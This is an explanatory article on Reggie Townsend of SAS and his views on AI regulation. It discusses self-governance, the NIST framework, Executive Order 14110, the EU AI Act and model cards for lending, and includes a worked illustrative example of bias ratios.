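# Reggie Townsend on AI regulation, standards and risk-based policy

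## Townsend's roles and the rules he comments on

Reggie Townsend runs AI ethics and governance at SAS, an American software company, and used to sit on the committee that advises the US president on artificial intelligence. He wants close oversight of AI, and for now he expects much of it to come from the companies that use the technology. AI Magazine (2026) printed his prediction that corporate self-governance, meaning rules a firm sets and enforces for itself without a legal duty to, would supply the necessary guardrails while government regulation stayed inconsistent. He does not oppose regulation, but in a July 2026 podcast interview, StationLM's *Making Responsible AI Irresistible* (2026), he said that regulating AI is much harder than it sounds at the present pace of change, and that it is prudent to let things settle somewhat first. Asked in the same interview about the European Union's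 AI Act, he said that if he had to bet he would lean towards its advocates.

Both views rest on Townsend's idea that an AI model's risk depends on how it is used. He told StationLM that a company can use one model to judge loan applications, sort insurance claims and screen job applicants, and that each use carries its own level of harm and its own value. He calls each of these a use case, and he thinks companies should direct their oversight at use cases because checking the model alone misses most of what can go wrong.

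### SAS and his work there

SAS, founded in 1976 and based in Cary, North Carolina, sells analytics and AI software to customers including banks, hospitals and governments. It does not build large language models from scratch, and its generative AI features rely on models from other firms. In its public guide to the EU AI Act, SAS compares its products to a toolbox that customers use to build their own systems. This matters for arguments about regulation because a customer can use a general statistical tool to build something harmless or something that decides who gets a mortgage.

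Townsend came to SAS from the commercial side of the industry. He worked at Motorola, IBM and Sun Microsystems before joining the company about eleven years ago, according to the 2026 episode notes of The Bridgecast, a business technology podcast. By April 2022 he was director of its Data Ethics Practice, the group that works with SAS's engineers and consultants on such things as detecting bias in a model and explaining its outputs. He later became a vice president. His current title, in the company biography SAS's *Reggie Townsend*, is Vice President of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact, and the post covers the ethics practice, advice to customers on AI governance, accessibility work and a team that follows standards and regulations. (SAS is not consistent about this: a press release that circulated in September 2026, SAS's *For agentic AI ROI, invest in human judgment*, still calls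 him Vice President, Data Ethics.)

The regulatory team used to be associated with the word "compliance". Townsend told StationLM that he disliked the term and redefined the job around "risk intelligence" because he thought nobody wants to see the compliance person arrive. He has also overseen the design of SAS AI Navigator, a product that lets a company list its AI use cases, link each one to the models and internal policies behind it, and check it against the EU AI Act or the rules in places such as New York and Colorado.

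Townsend therefore has a commercial stake in AI regulation, though that doesn't make his views wrong. New rules would burden SAS as a seller of AI, but they would also give its customers a reason to buy governance software.

His interest in use cases predates the product. In an interview with Weldon (2022) in *U.S. Seeks Expert Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the example of a lender whose software ties creditworthiness to a ZIP code with a history of redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones. Creditworthy people lose out because of where they were born, and automation makes this worse by removing the loan officer who might have noticed. His rule of thumb was to look after the most vulnerable people first, assuming that everyone better placed would then be all right too. He thought firms could measure the risk of discrimination and reduce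 some of it, but that no one could eliminate it.

Townsend also sits on the board of EqualAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in the development and use of AI. He joined the board in 2022, the same year he joined the federal committee. Miriam Vogel, EqualAI's chief executive, was the committee's first chair at the time.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress provided for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. A section of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, sets out its duties and requires it to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. Its remit covered thirteen topics from the start, including American competitiveness, the state of the science and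 the effect of AI on jobs. Another was accountability and legal rights, which included considering "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches" to overseeing AI systems.

The Commerce Department announced the committee's first 27 members on 14 April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists more members from industry than from any other group. Twelve, including Townsend, worked for technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic, and a thirteenth came from BSA, the software industry's trade association. Seven were academics, and the other seven came from nonprofits and similar bodies, such as the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The committee first met in May 2022.

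NAIAC has no power to make rules. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (September 2024) limits it to functioning "solely as an advisory body", and the president can ignore its recommendations. Members are unpaid apart from travel expenses and serve at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce, generally for three years and for no more than two consecutive terms.

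In an August 2023 interview, BigDATAwire's *Meet Reggie Townsend, a 2023 Datanami Person to Watch* (2023), Townsend said he sat on two of the committee's subcommittees. One dealt with workforce readiness, which he explained as what citizens need to inherit an economy driven by AI. The other dealt with the government's own use of AI and how it could benefit the public. Neither dealt mainly with regulating private companies, so his seat on the committee is weaker evidence of his views on regulation than it may seem.

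The charter also requires the full committee to debate and agree on any recommendation before it goes to the president, so a subcommittee cannot send advice by itself. Members who mention their seat when speaking in a personal capacity must add that their views are their own. The group that produced NAIAC's reports included a union official, several law and computer science professors and some of SAS's competitors. It would be a mistake to read a sentence from one of those reports as Townsend's opinion, or to treat his interviews as committee policy. SAS's corporate statements are separate from both, because they represent the position of a company with customers and legal obligations.

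In a draft report of January 2025 advising the second Trump administration, the committee called for "a comprehensive and unified U.S. policy on AI governance" and more money for federal work on testing AI systems (NAIAC, 2025). It also proposed a national campaign to teach Americans the basics of AI. Townsend calls AI literacy a personal passion project, so he presumably cares about the campaign, but this was the committee's collective advice and he may not have written any of it.

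It is not entirely clear when Townsend left the committee. A three-year term beginning in April 2022 would have run until about April 2025, so he was probably still a member when the committee voted for that draft on 28 January 2025, a vote recorded in Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). Later biographies disagree. In February 2026 AI Magazine described him as still serving on the committee, while The Bridgecast's notes from the same year say that he "previously served". The committee's official web page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, does not settle the question. As of July 2026, it listed no upcoming meetings and offered the names of current members only on request.

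The best evidence is Townsend's own correction of the StationLM host when she referred to his advising the White House: "I'm not in the position of advising the White House any longer." He did not say when he stopped. Most likely, he left when his first term ended in 2025 and some biographies are out of date, but a short second term would also fit the record.

### Three sets of rules

Most of what Townsend says about regulation concerns three documents, two American and one European, which differ considerably in legal force.

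The first is the AI Risk Management Framework, or NIST AI RMF, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards, and it does not police companies. Many bodies had already issued principles for AI, and NIST's complaint about them, in its slide presentation *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, was that they were too high-level for the people who had to carry them out. The framework sorts the practical work into four functions:

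- **Govern** means building a culture that takes risk seriously and making particular people responsible for it.
- **Map** means working out the setting in which a system will operate, whom it could affect and what it is supposed to achieve.
- **Measure** means testing the system with repeatable methods, and tracking known risks over time.
- **Manage** means preventing the harms that the earlier work has identified and responding to those that happen anyway, if necessary by switching the system off.

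NIST gives the example of a bank that uses facial recognition to sign up new customers. The bank would apply the four functions to that specific use, which is close to how Townsend talks about use cases.

The second is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), sets out eight principles, covering safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so most of its force fell on federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it without Congress. President Trump did so in January 2025. The order opens by describing AI's potential for "both promise and peril". Townsend had used the same pairing in April 2022, when SAS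 announced his appointment to NAIAC, but the phrase was common enough by then that the overlap is little evidence of a connection.

The EU AI Act is the only statute of the three. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act is risk-based, which means its rules get stricter as the possible harm grows, and it has four levels of risk. It bans unacceptable practices, such as using systems that purposely manipulate or deceive people. High-risk systems, such as those that manage critical infrastructure or act as a safety component of a product, are legal but subject to heavy duties. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. Minimal-risk systems, such as the AI in a video game, face no new requirements.

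The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. SAS is a provider when it sells an AI system and a deployer when its own staff use one. A customer that builds a high-risk system with SAS's tools may take on a provider's duties.

### From self-governance to binding law

These rules can be ordered by who can enforce them, starting with self-governance. SAS has an AI Oversight Committee, made up of staff from different departments and regions, which reviews the company's AI projects and reports to its top executives. No law required SAS to set it up in that form, and SAS could change it at any time. Members of such a body know the products and can act before any legislature does, but the company is checking itself. For example, SAS staff made inquiries in their own departments about whether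 the company was doing anything the EU AI Act prohibits, and on that basis SAS concluded that it was not. That may well be correct, but outsiders have to rely on SAS's own account.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the usual example of a voluntary standard. An outside body writes the rules, so a customer can compare two suppliers against the same text. A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law, but it can become bound by it if a customer writes the framework into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute.

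Binding law is at the far end, and a public authority or a court can enforce it with penalties. The EU AI Act is binding law, and Townsend told StationLM that any firm that wants to do business in the EU has to comply with it, wherever the firm is from.

Many measures fall between the two. SAS has signed one of them, the European Commission's AI Pact, in which more than 130 companies have promised to start applying the Act's principles ahead of schedule. Nobody can fine a company for breaking that promise, but the Act will take effect whether or not the company keeps it.

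Townsend described to StationLM a set of layers in which each company writes its values into its policies and each country writes its values into law, with the law overriding company policy in most nations. He also observed that most organisations have more internal policies than external regulations. If he is right, most of the rules employees meet at work already come from self-governance.

But in Townsend's account, self-governance depends partly on the prospect of regulation. When BigDATAwire asked him in 2023 what makes companies take AI ethics seriously, he named two incentives. Companies want to avoid the financial and reputational damage that follows a privacy scandal or a case of discrimination, and they want to stay ahead of regulations that governments were then developing. The second incentive only works on a company that expects those regulations to come.

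## How early and how tightly government should regulate

Townsend gave his clearest answer on timing in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In Axios' *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023), he doubted regulators could ever outrun innovation and questioned whether they should try. He argued that if innovation is part of the nation's lifeblood, the country should let it happen and watch it closely. Once a technology starts to reach critical mass, he said, "we then harness it so that it doesn't create undue harm."

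Townsend didn't say what would count as critical mass. It could mean the number of people who use AI or the number whose lives it affects. These can be very different, because a bank can use AI to score a million customers who have never opened a chatbot. He also didn't say whether harnessing AI would take new laws or whether regulators could do it with their existing powers.

He had probably already discussed how tight the rules should be, at a session with reporters in Singapore that most likely took place in late 2022. Tech Wire Asia's article on the session, *Making regulations work for the morphing world of Artificial Intelligence*, is undated, but it gives SAS's age as 46 years. Townsend used the same number in TahawulTech's *Understanding the mechanics behind AI regulation and human equity*, an interview at an event that SAS held in Dubai on 27 October 2022, and he later told Axios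 47.

Townsend said there that regulators should create "a wide enough field of play", and that companies have a responsibility to stay within it or hold themselves to higher principles. In the reporter's paraphrase, legal compliance is the lowest threshold, and governments should avoid setting standards so high that no one can meet them. SAS adds its own principles of human well-being, agency and equity, and Townsend said the company had refused to work with some organisations because of its principles. He later told Singh, in *The greatest risk with Gen AI isn't the tech, its misplaced trust*, that SAS has a "duty to care", which means doing the right thing whether or not it brings in revenue.

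A conscientious company may adopt stricter principles than the law requires, but the companies most likely to hurt people are also the least likely to do so. They will do only what the law requires, so much depends on where governments set the legal minimum. Townsend doesn't trust the market to protect people where the law doesn't. In Singapore he said that rushing products out and letting the marketplace fix the bugs felt "a bit dangerous" when the technology helps decide people's health care, or their guilt or innocence.

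### The car analogy

Townsend tends to treat AI as one more in a long line of technologies. In September 2022, according to IT World Canada, he told a Toronto audience that AI has risks and rewards like any other instrument. In Singapore he applied this view to regulation, using the car as an example.

Townsend said that because AI systems learn over time, they will create situations that no one anticipated. Courts will have to settle some of the resulting disputes, and he thought people should be comfortable with that because something similar happened with cars. The first drivers shared the street with horses and pedestrians, and there were no sidewalks, stop signs or traffic signals. Standards and insurance laws came later. He concluded that AI is on a very similar path, and that people can take what worked from the past and leave the bad parts behind.

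This history is about right, but the bad parts were very bad. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. Congress didn't give the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads every year. In fairness to Townsend, states and cities had already brought in useful regulation, including licences, speed limits and signals, and deaths per mile driven fell by roughly three quarters between the early 1920s and 1966. But Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, and federal rules didn't require seat belts of any kind in new American cars until 1968. Delay is easier to defend while nobody knows the remedy, but once the remedy is known, waiting mostly leads to more deaths.

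AI may also spread too fast for the same sequence to work. Towns had years to watch traffic grow because carmakers had to build each car, but a software company can send a new model to thousands of customers overnight. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations argued that AI's speed and scale make it harder to monitor, and that most companies don't yet have a system for governing it. Speed also helps in one way, because a company can correct or withdraw software just as quickly, while an unsafe car may stay on the road for fifteen years.

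The more serious difference is that everyone can see a car crash, but someone turned down by a biased lending model usually can't tell that bias was the reason. She therefore doesn't sue, and no court makes the ruling that Townsend's sequence relies on.

He used a car analogy again in November 2023, this time to defend governance inside companies. "Governance does slow us down," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Unlocking the power of AI while safeguarding personal data sovereignty* (2023), adding that we have speed limits for a reason. This analogy supports earlier regulation better than his first one does, because a speed limit applies before anybody crashes and drivers don't choose it.

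### Waiting for stability

By July 2026 Townsend was still counselling patience. His remark to StationLM that regulating AI is harder than it sounds came in a discussion of fraud. The host had described people who take photos of strangers' cars from social media and use them in false insurance claims. Townsend pointed out that this is already illegal, so the next step is enforcement, and technology companies could help by refusing to accept pictures that show a registration number. He made the remark in reply to an imagined listener who says "just regulate it". His word for the settled state he wants society to get closer to first was "homeostasis", though he thought people should try to reduce the harms in the meantime. (StationLM's text is a machine transcript that sometimes turns SAS into "SaaS", so the sense of his remarks is more certain than the exact wording.)

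Townsend was much less patient with companies. When the host asked how one person could oversee 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), he said a company should find a way to govern all 10,000, and if it can't, "you stop until you can." He called it a false notion that AI's advance is inevitable and that nobody can do anything about it.

Townsend also insists that "humans are accountable for what humans create." He thinks this applies to AI just as it does to cars and lawnmowers, and that it covers the people who design, deploy or use a system. He rejects legal personhood for AI, partly because he thinks treating systems as independent actors would give their designers even more power.

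These statements are consistent if companies and governments have different jobs, with companies showing restraint now and governments passing a statute later. A company knows what its agents do and can switch them off immediately, but a legislature has to write a definition of an agent that will still make sense in five years.

In the 2026 interview, Townsend's remedy for a company that ought to stop and doesn't was for people to vote for competent and courageous leaders and to stop funding those who lack such values, which would take years. He gave a firmer answer in SiliconANGLE's *National AI Advisory Committee seeks to head off disruption* (2024), from an interview segment that SAS sponsored. He said that many existing laws regulate AI and that anyone hoping for permission to "run roughshod" won't get it. But those laws mostly punish harm after it happens, and few would force a company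 to halt unsupervised agents that haven't hurt anybody yet.

His principle of accountability also leaves open who should be liable. In Dubai in 2022 he compared SAS to a carmaker, which passes some of the responsibility and liability to the buyer along with the car. He thought responsibility would ultimately lie with the user, although SAS could define the intended uses of its tools and watch for unintended ones. That position benefits toolmakers such as SAS. The 2026 version spreads accountability along the whole chain, which seems fairer, but a rejected loan applicant still needs a law that establishes whom she can sue.

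Townsend advised government to wait in both 2023 and 2026, but he changed the condition for ending the wait. In 2023 government was to step in when AI reached critical mass, and in 2026 it was to hold back until things settled into homeostasis. These conditions can conflict, because a technology can be in use everywhere while still changing every month. The Cicero Institute's *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It* cites a survey in which 88% of small businesses said they use AI tools, which looks like critical mass on any reasonable definition. His 2023 condition for stepping in therefore appears to be met, though AI is still changing too quickly to meet his 2026 one. The weakest part of his case for waiting is that he didn't say how anyone would recognise homeostasis, which may not arrive for a very long time if AI keeps improving quickly.

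He also changed how he talks about whether governance slows innovation. In CIO&Leader's *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise. It Is a Leadership Test*, an interview from around the start of 2026, he said people should dismiss the idea that it does, since governance gives innovation direction. This appears to contradict his 2023 remark. Both could be true, because a review can delay one project and save the company from several bad ones, but the earlier remark was franker about the delay. Both remarks were about governance within companies, so we can't infer from them whether he thinks government regulation slows innovation.

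### Small firms

Townsend's concern for small companies is another reason he wants regulation to leave businesses wide latitude. He told StationLM that a global company like SAS can adjust to new rules, while startups need space to operate and may be less able to adapt. He gave no figures and didn't specifically mention compliance costs.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. It puts the cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. That is about 4% of revenue for a company with $400,000 in sales, but a negligible share for one with $4 billion. The article also describes work by Harvard Kennedy School researchers in which a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13% operating margin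 into a 7% loss.

The Harvard result is less general than it sounds. Tripling the startup's fixed compliance costs cut its margin by 20 percentage points, so if nothing else changed, those costs must already have been a tenth of its revenue. The California figure covers privacy and security rules, which also apply to many businesses that don't use AI. Much of the complaint in Fortune is that each jurisdiction defines the key terms differently, so a company has to analyse the same system several times. A single national law would fix that even if Congress passed it early.

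Townsend seems relaxed about differences between countries' AI rules. In TahawulTech's *Balancing innovation while preserving humanity is key in AI era* (2025), he compared them to electrical standards, which vary but work well enough with an adapter. SAS can adapt to each country's rules itself, but a startup would probably have to buy help, possibly from SAS.

Townsend's view of risk also limits how much leniency small firms can claim. If risk depends on what a system does, a three-person startup that screens job applicants for large employers can wrongly reject as many people as a big vendor can. It makes sense to give small firms lighter paperwork, but not a general exemption.

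### The case for early duties

Some of the best support for regulating early comes from Townsend himself. In *Written Statement of Reggie Townsend*, Townsend (2023) told a Senate forum that AI had for some time posed real risks in health care, public safety and banking. He said there was "ample evidence" of these risks, and he wanted most of the effort to go into addressing them and less into speculation about the end of humanity. If the evidence was ample in 2023, lawmakers in those areas seem to have little reason to wait for more.

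Waiting also makes harm harder to undo. A company that adopts a hiring tool reorganises its work around it and may let go of the people who used to do the job, so replacing the tool gets more expensive every year. Townsend described a similar problem at SAS, telling CIO&Leader that the company had just overhauled its financial system at great expense and now had to think carefully about whether and how to add AI to it. He also told StationLM that companies should consider standards and regulations while they are still designing a process, that older organisations now have to retrofit theirs, and that time is running out to change this cheaply. This suggests that rules cost less when they come early.

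Some of the damage perpetuates itself. When a lender's model wrongly rejects people from one neighbourhood, those people never get the chance to repay a loan, so the lender has no record that they would have. The next model is trained on the same records and repeats the mistake. If lawmakers wait ten years until they feel certain enough to act, the lender will have ten years of data that appear to justify its rejections.

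Early rules don't have to predict the technology. A rule could require organizations to test a system before it makes decisions about people, keep records, and tell those people how to appeal. These duties would apply to both a simple scoring formula and an advanced agent.

### The case for existing law and markets

The opposing view is close to the American approach Townsend described to SiliconANGLE in 2023, which is to go slowly on regulation, see where the technology is headed and let the courts build up precedents. Europeans, by contrast, he said, prefer to set rules around what people expect AI to do in 10, 15 or 20 years.

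Supporters of waiting to regulate AI can argue that the most important rules already exist. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, whether a loan officer or a model does it, and a law about results doesn't go out of date when the software changes. Judges can also see what happened, while a legislature acting early has to guess, and its mistakes tend to stay. Townsend said in Dubai that many countries were reluctant to set rules in advance because rules are so hard to withdraw later. He said SAS was keeping in line with that view, though it isn't clear how far he was endorsing it.

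One reason for the difficulty is that companies which have paid to comply with a rule then benefit when it keeps competitors out. The Cicero Institute calls the current wave of state AI laws "textbook regulatory capture", since large corporations have legal teams and small ones don't. It adds that people lose out when rules slow the spread of a useful tool, and it cites a study of more than 7,700 small businesses in which those that increased their use of AI added about 1.7% more staff than their peers within six months. (Businesses that are already growing may simply be quicker to buy software, so AI didn't necessarily cause the hiring.)

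Markets also provide some protection against bad AI systems. A bank that buys a poor fraud detector loses money and switches supplier. But this protects the people who pay for a system much better than the people it is used to judge. A job applicant isn't a customer of the company that screened her out, so she can't take her business elsewhere.

### What evidence would decide between them

The dispute depends largely on how much harm existing law catches. Researchers could send lenders or employers applications that differ only in a protected trait such as race, then compare the discrimination they find with the number of complaints and court cases. If most victims never learn what happened to them, relying on the courts will fail however good the laws are. New duties would add little if complaints and lawsuits pick up most cases and companies then change their systems.

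It would also help to know what happens after a company fixes a faulty model. Lawmakers can safely wait to regulate if the people the model rejected soon get loans and jobs elsewhere, but not if those people are still worse off five years later.

Estimates of the cost of regulation need to come from AI rules themselves and be broken down by company size. The patchwork of American state rules that Fortune criticizes lets economists compare how many new AI companies start in states that impose duties and in similar states that don't. Clearly fewer new small firms in the states with duties would support Townsend's call for space, especially if the rules did little to reduce discrimination.

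Until someone does this work, the case for imposing duties early looks stronger in lending, hiring and health care, where the harms are familiar and the people harmed often can't tell that they have been. Waiting is easier to justify where the customer bears the loss and can see it.

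## American policy: the 2023 executive order, model cards and NIST standards

Townsend's most detailed proposals for American policy date from the autumn of 2023. On 30 October he was at the White House to watch President Biden sign Executive Order 14110. Two days later, as he recounted on SAS's blog, he spoke at a Senate forum hosted by the four senators leading a bipartisan effort to develop guardrails for AI.

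### The executive order

He liked the order. In an opinion piece for Federal Times that December, he wrote that he had told the forum it was "an opportunity to unlock innovation". (The phrase isn't in his written statement, so he presumably said it aloud.)

Townsend singled out a modest part of the 2023 executive order, in which Biden told federal agencies to improve their own employees' understanding of AI. Townsend wanted the government to do the same for other workers and for people without jobs. He proposed a national AI literacy campaign, investment in formal education, and informal teaching through public sessions and social media. He argued that AI systems already evaluate and influence people every day, and that people need to know the basics before they can weigh the risks for themselves.

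Townsend didn't discuss the order's toughest provision, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. SAS doesn't build such models, so his praise for the order is weak evidence that he would welcome a federal requirement that applied to SAS.

NAIAC's *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023) separately declared strong support for the order. The members were especially pleased that Biden had adopted recommendations from their first annual report, including appointing chief AI officers and spreading the use of the NIST AI RMF. Townsend mentioned neither measure in his article.

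Others thought the order went much too far. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, calling it excessively regulatory and an obstacle to innovation, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was delighted. In a post that The Washington Times (2025) quoted, he blamed the order on "AI doomers & decels" ("decels" are people who want to slow AI down) and said that most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster". Trump soon told his staff to look for agency actions under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*.

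Gourley and Townsend both judged the order by its effect on innovation and reached opposite conclusions. Some of the work it gave to agencies was meant to help innovators, such as a pilot scheme to share computing power with researchers, and those parts seem unlikely to have burdened anyone. The critics have a stronger case if they mean what agencies would have done next, because official guidance often becomes mandatory. But the order lasted less than fifteen months, too short a time to tell whether that would have happened. Townsend doesn't appear to have commented publicly on its revocation.

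### The Senate statement

In his written statement to the forum, Townsend set out three themes. The first was AI literacy, on the same lines as his article.

He called the second "inclusive contribution", meaning that people the technology industry has tended to leave out should help design and build AI as well as buy it. Most people who build AI mean well, he wrote, but "impact disregards intention". He suggested consulting a wide range of experts before applying AI in health, finance or law enforcement. He also wanted Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who can't afford their own.

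The third theme, "demonstrable trustworthiness", came closest to regulation. Townsend said the government should aim for standards that are "simple, yet robust" and that include four capabilities. He didn't define them, but for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans they would mean roughly this:

- Bias detection is comparing how the model treats different groups of applicants.
- Explainability is being able to tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against her.
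- Decision auditability is keeping good enough records for an outsider to reconstruct the decision later.
- Model monitoring is checking that the model still works as conditions change.

Models need monitoring because they become less accurate as conditions change. One trained on data about borrowers in a boom may predict poorly in a recession. Townsend therefore wanted any standard to cover, at a minimum, a model's training data, the people and process behind the model, and its intended use and audience. He thought AI providers should also give customers a way to measure performance, with reports that show whether a model has "overstepped or underperformed its intended use".

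This is quite a demanding list, but he didn't say who would enforce it. He named no regulator, penalty or licence, and he offered his specific proposals as "ideas for consideration". When he wrote that providers "should" do something, he didn't say whether he meant a legal duty or good practice. The statement was only a few pages long, and the senators it addressed were still gathering ideas. Even so, a senator who wanted to turn it into a bill would have had to decide what should happen to a company that refused to keep the records he described.

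### A model card for a lender

Townsend's most concrete idea was the model card, a short document that describes a model's training data, intended use and performance. A group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2018. Townsend compared them to the nutrition labels on food and thought that consumers, creators and regulators could all use them.

The illustrative card below, with fictional figures, describes a model that a bank uses to decide on personal loans. It uses the example of ZIP codes and redlining that Townsend gave Weldon in 2022.

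| Item | What the card records |
|---|---|
| Training data | 200,000 of the bank's past loans, with each borrower's income, education and ZIP code |
| Intended use | Approving or rejecting personal loans of up to $25,000, but not mortgages |
| Approval rate in formerly redlined ZIP codes | 42% (1,680 of 4,000 applicants) |
| Approval rate in all other ZIP codes | 60% (6,000 of 10,000 applicants) |
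| Ratio of the two rates | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 88% in a test on 10,000 past loans; the bank reviews the model if this falls below 85% |

The ratio is 42 divided by 60, or 0.70. If the bank had approved 60% of both groups, another 720 people from the formerly redlined ZIP codes would have got loans. U.S. agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring. That isn't a rule for lenders, but a manager who saw a ratio of 0.70 should want to know why.

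The ratio doesn't prove that the model is unfair, because the two groups may differ in income or debt. But the manager can see from the card where to look first. The training data include ZIP codes, so the bank could train the model again without them and see whether the gap narrows. It might not narrow much. Townsend told Weldon that a person's education can also be a factor in a credit decision, and a neighbourhood's history affects what education people get.

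The overall accuracy figure can hide much lower accuracy for one group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 test loans went to formerly redlined ZIP codes, and that the model is 80% accurate there and 90% accurate elsewhere. Overall accuracy is then 88%, as on the card. If accuracy in the redlined ZIP codes fell to 70%, the overall figure would fall only to 86%, and the bank would have no reason to review anything. The card needs a separate accuracy figure for each group. But each extra figure makes the card harder for an ordinary person to read, which makes it difficult for standards to be both simple and robust, as Townsend hopes.

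A bigger problem is that nobody has to act on the card. The bank chooses what triggers a review. SAS's *A Nutrition Label for AI Models* (2024) says that users of its cards set the thresholds that determine whether a model is performing as expected, so a bank that wants fewer warnings can set a lower one. Unless a law requires it, the bank doesn't have to publish the card, show it to the people it turned down or do anything about the 0.70.

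The comparison with food labels supports mandatory model cards better than voluntary ones. American food companies could mostly choose whether to print nutrition labels until Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring them on most packaged food. A shopper can read the label before buying, while a loan applicant would probably never see the model card.

### The NIST framework and its consortium

For model cards to be comparable, someone has to decide what goes on them. Government and companies could write voluntary standards together. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency developed the framework this way over 18 months, drawing on more than 240 organisations.

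In February 2024 SAS joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations that NIST set up to help develop measurements and standards for AI. Townsend said in SAS's announcement that the consortium would provide "a crucial service" by bringing responsibility and collaboration to AI innovation.

Townsend has said very little in public about the NIST AI RMF, and he doesn't appear to have said what he thinks of it or whether it should stay voluntary. He didn't mention it in his Senate statement or his Federal Times article. His employer, SAS, called the framework "a valuable tool" for organisations "in the absence of official regulations" in a 2024 press release about its model cards. SAS also published a workflow that turns NIST's recommendations into steps, such as checking that a model performs similarly for different protected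 groups. Townsend's remarks in the press release are about customers who are enthusiastic about AI but cautious about using it.

In its first annual report, NAIAC (2023) urged the White House to support the framework's adoption by government and business and to promote it abroad. Townsend was one of the 26 members behind the report, which carries a disclaimer that it may not represent each member's complete opinion.

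One objection to voluntary standards is that they bind only the organizations that choose to follow them. In the lending example, a bank that doesn't care about fairness won't make a model card. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that voluntary frameworks are not a sufficient substitute for regulation and legislation.

NAIAC's members seem to have shared some of this worry. They wrote in the same report that the United States "must proactively establish mandates and mechanisms" for trustworthy AI. They asked for enough money to enforce civil rights law where AI is involved, and said people should always have some recourse against an automated decision, such as a human who can intervene. In October 2023 they issued a recommendation on how to apply the NIST framework in a way that respects rights.

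It is harder to say where Townsend stood on enforceable rights. NAIAC's website later listed a working group on rights, trust and safety, chaired by Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, Daniel Ho of Stanford and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Townsend wasn't in that group, but he co-chaired the one on education and awareness and belonged to another on work. These roles make it more likely that he helped shape the committee's advice on AI literacy, but they don't show what he thought about enforceable rights.

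Voluntary standards can make binding ones practical, because legislators can't sensibly require companies to measure bias until someone has worked out how. That takes years, and the federal government's priorities have changed in the meantime. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. The 2023 text defines trustworthy AI partly as AI that is "fair with harmful bias managed". NIST could keep that phrase and still follow its instructions, but if it drops the phrase, the framework will be much less useful against practices like redlining.

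In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology (ANSI, *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, 2026). Earlier members, including SAS, have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. But one of the consortium's six task groups is working on "AI Documentation Cards", so the idea closest to Townsend's Senate proposal has survived the change of president. A common format would help a great deal, because each company can now decide what its cards leave out.

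The newest federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind, and NIST (2026) has begun to use it. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names six companies, not including SAS, that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditors would go further than Townsend's model cards, since a company can write a card without anyone else checking it. He doesn't appear to have commented on the accord, the revision of the framework or the new consortium.

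### SAS's commercial interest

SAS sells products that Townsend's standards would make necessary. When he recommended model cards to the Senate in November 2023, the company was already working on its own. BigDATAwire's *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI* (2023) had listed them that May among the features of Viya, SAS's main AI platform, though SAS didn't release them until the summer of 2024. Townsend's Senate statement ends with a section about SAS that doesn't mention the company's model cards. He has since said on SAS's product page that they are "the most robust, understandable and easy-to-use" in the industry.

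Three months after the forum, SAS's announcement about the consortium listed "bias detection, explainability, decision auditability, model monitoring" among Viya's features. Townsend's statement had listed the same four capabilities in the same order.

He may still have been sincere. He had given Weldon a similar list in July 2022, more than a year before the forum, and said his team was building tools to match it. Someone who thinks bias detection is important will naturally build it and recommend it. But the senators would have been better informed if he had told them about the product. Anyone writing such a standard should also ask companies that don't sell governance software whether something cheaper would do.

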